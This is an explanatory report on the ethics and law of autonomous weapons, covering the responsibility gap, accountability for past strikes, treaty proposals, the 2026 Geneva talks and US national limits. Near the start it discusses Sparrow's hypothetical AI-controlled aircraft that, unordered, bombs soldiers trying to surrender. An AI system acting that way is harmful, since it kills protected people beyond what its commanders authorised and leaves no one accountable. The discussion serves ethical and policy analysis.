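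Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, turned this difference into an objection to autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, deliberately bombing enemy soldiers who had clearly signalled that they wanted to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asked who would be to blame if nobody had ordered or could have predicted the attack.

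Sparrow first considered blaming the programmers, but that seems unfair if they honestly warned the military that the system might sometimes choose wrongly. He then considered the commander who sent the aircraft. He argued that the more the machine makes its own choices, the less the commander controls them, and that it is unfair to punish people for what they could neither control nor foresee. The machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished, because it cannot suffer. That leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

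Sparrow's conclusion also depends on the premise that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought we owe at least this much to the people we kill, because letting them die with nobody accountable treats their lives as though they did not matter. Stephens appears to accept something close to this premise when he says that people want someone to be responsible. He and Sparrow disagree about whether a commander can be that person.

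Defenders of autonomous weapons usually say that humans can still be held responsible for what the weapons do. Commanders choose whether to launch, where and for how long, and they can learn how often the weapon makes mistakes. An officer who sends a poorly tested weapon over a crowded town acts recklessly, even if no one could have predicted which house it would hit. We already judge artillery officers this way, even though they cannot predict exactly where each shell will land.

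This reply seems right for many existing weapons. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank makes a kind of error its testers could have measured and its commander could have planned for. The reply is less convincing for Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which does something no test had revealed. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on how predictable the weapon is, and a system that keeps learning after its tests would widen it.

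The law matches this division only roughly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that this doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly for launching an unlawful attack. But they would generally have to prove intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, so a commander who was only careless might escape conviction.

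The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a different answer in 2016. According to the summary in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), responsibility for a mistake depends on the circumstances, falling sometimes on the operator and sometimes on a defence contractor. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government approves a weapon expected to attack wrongly once in 1,000 uses. If the real rate is five in 1,000 because the manufacturer hid a fault, the manufacturer is to blame. If a crew uses the weapon in snow despite the testers' warning, the crew is to blame. If the weapon makes its one expected mistake in conditions the testers approved, perhaps nobody has done wrong, though officials still have to defend accepting that error rate.

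Simpson and Müller thought such a result could be acceptable if using the weapon distributed the risks of war fairly. Stephens could adopt much of this view, but doing so would weaken his promise that a person is accountable for every lethal decision. He would also have to say when the people who make the system are to blame, a question he left open with Swisher.

The American Philosophical Association (APA) blog post even counts the spreading of blame as a benefit. It argues that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of a country's wars, and that a weapon that reliably obeyed the law would relieve them of some of it. This is in tension with Stephens's wish for someone to blame, but it may be part of what he meant when he told Swisher that "dirty" jobs for machines include decisions that you don't want people making. If some of those are decisions to kill, he wants to spare people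 the decision and still have them answer for it.

### What happens to the people in the loop

Stephens's argument also assumes that militaries hold people responsible for mistakes. The US record on this is poor. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a computerized combat system, but its captain decided to fire. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing. The Navy punished nobody. The families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case against both in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

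The Pentagon likewise disciplined nobody for the mistaken Kabul drone strike of August 2021. In both cases, investigators knew who had approved the attack. Having a human in the loop makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but a government still has to choose to do so.

People may also use the machine as an excuse. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers relied on a program called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described his role as a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts must check each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike, but the approval added little judgment and let everyone involved blame someone or something else. Jacobin's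 *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, likewise introduces the current danger as AI that directs weapons with "minimal human oversight".

Soldiers also make terrible mistakes without software, as Ramos (2026) acknowledges in the title of *We Shot the Wrong People*. His case for human judgment opens in August 2009, with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. A platoon that exhausted may well judge worse than a rested commander who set careful limits beforehand.

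A commander can therefore exercise real judgment before launch, and US policy already allows for this. But accountability requires more than a record of who gave the order. Suppose a commander sends Furys to attack any aircraft that enters a given area over the next half hour, and one of them shoots down an airliner. An investigator would need to know whether the commander had checked the airline routes, what error rate testers had found in similar conditions, and who had decided that half an hour was short enough. Without these records, the commander can blame the software for picking the target, while the manufacturer blames the commander for where the aircraft were sent.

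## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned in advance

Good records help a government judge a commander after an attack, but supporters of a preemptive ban want countries to agree, before a class of weapons is widely used, that no commander should have it.

Stephens does not say in his interviews with Swisher or Arena whether he would support banning autonomous weapons in advance. The best clue to his view is his remark to Sourcery that "you can't be a pacifist without a government monopoly on violence", meaning that a person can safely refuse to fight only where a government stops everyone else from attacking. No world government polices countries, so Stephens would probably doubt that the United States could safely give up a useful weapon because its rivals had promised to do the same. His arguments about precision and deterrence also suggest that he would be skeptical of a ban.

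Stephens need not oppose every treaty, though. If he meant it strictly when he told Swisher he wanted a human in the loop, he already accepts much of what the narrower proposals would require. He would then disagree with their supporters mainly about whether other countries would comply.

### What a treaty would prohibit

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called machines with the discretion to take human lives "morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. Mind Matters (2020) quoted him in a piece that argued the opposite. In 2023 he made a more limited proposal, asking countries to agree by 2026 to prohibit weapons that both work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

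The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had proposed a similar division in 2021. It would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Armies could use the others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. They would also have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and a person would have to be able to step in.

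Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that bans some systems and regulates others. Its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that reveal what a person intends. It adds that opaque software makes it hard to hold operators or developers accountable, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities. PAX, a Dutch peace organization that co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asks for a ban on autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control" in *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death*.

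These proposals would treat the same weapon differently. A ban on all autonomous weapons would remove the Phalanx gun from warships. A ban on weapons that target people would allow the Phalanx and the munition that searches ten kilometres of road for tanks, but would outlaw a small drone that searches for men with rifles. The ICRC's further limits would probably prohibit using the munition on that road, because villagers use the road. A Fury sent to attack any aircraft in an area would pass or fail PAX's test depending on what "meaningful" control means, which countries have argued about for years.

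The distinction between people and objects has a good moral basis. A working tank remains a military object whatever its crew feels, but a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands gains legal protection. Software that searches for people has to detect such a surrender every time.

Public debate often leaves out these differences. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticizes a "ban or bust" mentality in which countries either ban all autonomous weapons or do nothing.

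Supporters of a preemptive ban want to act early because armies rarely give up weapons they depend on. Once a navy has armed submarines that fire while out of contact, for example, it will have crews, contracts and war plans built around them. But it is already late for a preemptive ban. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the countries pushing for a treaty cite AI-powered weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Countries could still act in advance against weapons that hunt people on their own, which are much less common than drones that finish an attack on a vehicle.

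### Cheating, inspection and better weapons

Opponents of a ban doubt that rivals would comply. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, says that trying to prevent the development of autonomous weapons "runs against everything we know" about technology in war. China's conduct gives opponents some reason for doubt. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China has expressed on-and-off support for some kind of ban while its army tries to automate nearly everything it does.

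China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons shows how a country could support a ban and give up almost nothing. It lists five features, including that nobody can intervene at any point and that nobody can switch the weapon off. Almost no army would want a weapon like that. A ban that used this definition would not cover any weapon with an off switch.

The danger of an enemy cheating on a ban depends on how much it gains by cheating. When aircraft fight under heavy jamming, the side whose aircraft can fire without human permission may win, so a country that kept a ban while its enemy broke it could lose a war. A drone that picks out individual people offers less of an advantage against a strong military, because a remotely piloted drone or an artillery shell can often do the same job. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore be safer to sign than a ban on all autonomous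 weapons.

Inspection is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a loitering munition has an operator in the loop. An army could show them a version that does, then remove the operator's role with a software update just before a war. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that militaries keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including the operator's command, which investigators could check after a suspicious incident. Investigators could catch some violations this way, but only afterwards and only if the country handed over the records. The records would also help meet Stephens's demand for an accountable person, with or without a treaty.

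A ban could also block weapons that would spare civilians. The Blog of the APA post goes further and argues that countries have a duty to use some autonomous weapons, because a country ought to use any technology that lowers the risks to its own soldiers and works as well as the alternatives. The duty covers only weapons that, on average, obey the law of war as well as systems with a human in the loop do. The post also argues that countries should pay to develop these weapons.

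The argument depends heavily on this condition, and no public combat data show that any weapon meets it when searching for people. An average error rate can also hide the danger of many weapons making the same mistake at once. If 1,000 operators each misjudge one target in 100, they will mostly make different mistakes, but a software fault in 1,000 munitions can make all of them attack the same model of school bus on the same morning, before anyone has time to withdraw them.

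Still, the objection is strong against a permanent ban on everything autonomous, since future software may well do better than tired soldiers. Countries could address it by limiting the ban to weapons that target people and agreeing to review it every few years. They would also lose little of AI's current benefit, because software that warns an analyst that a target has become a school would remain legal.

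### Lasers and landmines

Arms treaties have often restricted weapons that armies wanted. *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (Bergstrom, 2019) lists landmines, cluster munitions, exploding bullets and blinding lasers among the weapons that countries have banned or regulated over 150 years.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for acting early. Countries adopted it in 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing one but armies had hardly used them. China, Russia and the United States later joined, and no army has used blinding lasers widely since. The treaty has no inspectors. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs.

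But blinding lasers were easy to give up. Armies have many other ways to stop a soldier, and permanent blindness horrified even people who accepted killing in war. Autonomy is more useful, especially when an enemy jams communications. The laser treaty therefore suggests that a narrow early ban can hold when the weapon adds little, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a ban on Fury would hold.

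Landmines had been in use for decades before the 1997 treaty against them. About 160 countries have joined it, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though later wars pushed them up again. The United States never joined, but it used hardly any antipersonnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, so a treaty can probably influence countries that don't join.

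But Russia also stayed out of the treaty, and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Members found the ban easiest to keep when they did not expect to fight a neighbour that had never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian invasion.

The mine treaty also bans mines that people set off but allows those that vehicles set off. Negotiators already have a model, then, for treating weapons that target people differently from weapons that target tanks. Luckey's mine that recognizes a school bus could be legal under this treaty if only a vehicle could trigger it.

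### The talks in Geneva

The laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. According to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), the CCW's members met in Geneva for a review conference scheduled for 16–20 November 2026. Many hoped to start formal negotiations on a treaty.

On 29 October, 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Those countries did not necessarily support a ban, but more than 100 countries were also pushing for new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After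 Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, gives a detailed account of the week's drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, objectors had put brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the proposal's important parts and had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

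The majority kept making concessions. By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions called it "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

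When the conference ended on 21 November, its members had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise says they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Guterres's 2026 deadline has passed without a treaty, and the new target is 2028.

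Accounts differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny stresses Russia's objections, Løvold says that Russia and the United States both weakened the text, and Mills also names Israel as an opponent. Russia seems to have forced the last changes, but the outcome suited the US government, which had long opposed binding rules.

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as they did with landmines, or ask the General Assembly, which decides by vote, to start talks. Either route would avoid the CCW's veto and probably produce a stronger treaty that the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons would not join. Such a treaty could still make these weapons harder to sell and shameful to use, but it would not stop Russia or the United States from building them.

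### Leaving the limits to national governments

Without a treaty, each government decides what its weapons may do. Stephens seems comfortable leaving export decisions to the government. At a Bloomberg conference in 2026, he said that he does not personally decide which countries Anduril should refuse to sell to, because the government has "already kind of pre decided", according to CEOInterviews' *Trae Stephens on foreign military sales*. He was not talking about autonomy, though he might say the same about it.

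He also told the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington in March 2026 that "our federal government is not doing its job," as quoted in Fine Day Radio's *Defense tech executive blasts Congress, says China gaining military advantage*. He complained that gridlock and the tech industry's reluctance to work with the military were helping China. The same gridlock makes it hard to pass restraints on weapons, though a person can think Congress is too slow to build weapons and still trust it to restrain them.

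The Pentagon has moved to stop companies from setting their own limits on how it uses their AI. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. The law of war still applies under these terms, but no US law or treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, and the department can rewrite its own directive on them.

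This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the US military reportedly used in its strikes on Iran. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons with no human in the chain of decisions. Military officials said they would keep to lawful uses but refused the company's restrictions, and the Pentagon ended the contract, according to WHYY's *AI and the future of warfare*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He was not asking for a permanent ban, and said such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

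Both sides had a reasonable point. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and an army cannot easily plan around rules that a supplier might change during a war. But the company that builds a model may know best where that model fails, and under a contract that allows every lawful use, it can act on that knowledge only by refusing the work.

Stephens told Arena that the tech industry roughly believes it "operates with relative impunity", while the government believes it doesn't really need tech. He said both are wrong. He warned companies by recalling Microsoft, which the government "smacked pretty hard" for bundling its web browser with its other software. He thought the gap between the two sides had narrowed in the previous couple of months, and mentioned a White House policy document on how the Pentagon and AI labs should work together. He seems to want companies and officials to settle such disputes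 through closer contact.

Congress could set a limit that neither a company nor a defence secretary could drop. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported in June. The draft would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase closely follows the Pentagon's directive and is just as flexible, so the draft would make current policy harder to abandon but not much stricter. Stephens could probably accept it under either reading of his principle, because it requires a responsible commander but does not clearly require anyone to approve each attack.

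National limits also depend on officials who are independent of the companies they buy from. After the 2024 election, Donald Trump and his team consulted Stephens about reshaping the military, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anduril’s chair consulted with Trump on revamping US military* (Giles, Vance and Manson, 2024). Stephens's company sells autonomous aircraft, so he has an interest in how strict the rules on autonomy are. Governments still need advice from people who understand the technology, and being consulted does not mean that he wrote any of those rules.

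The Anthropic dispute adds a second kind of pressure, because the company lost its contract after asking for tighter limits. CIGI says the dispute also gave momentum to start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons. If this continues, officials will hear less and less from companies with doubts. Congress could partly correct for this by making the Pentagon publish which autonomous weapons have passed senior review, which have received waivers, and how often each type attacked the wrong target in tests.
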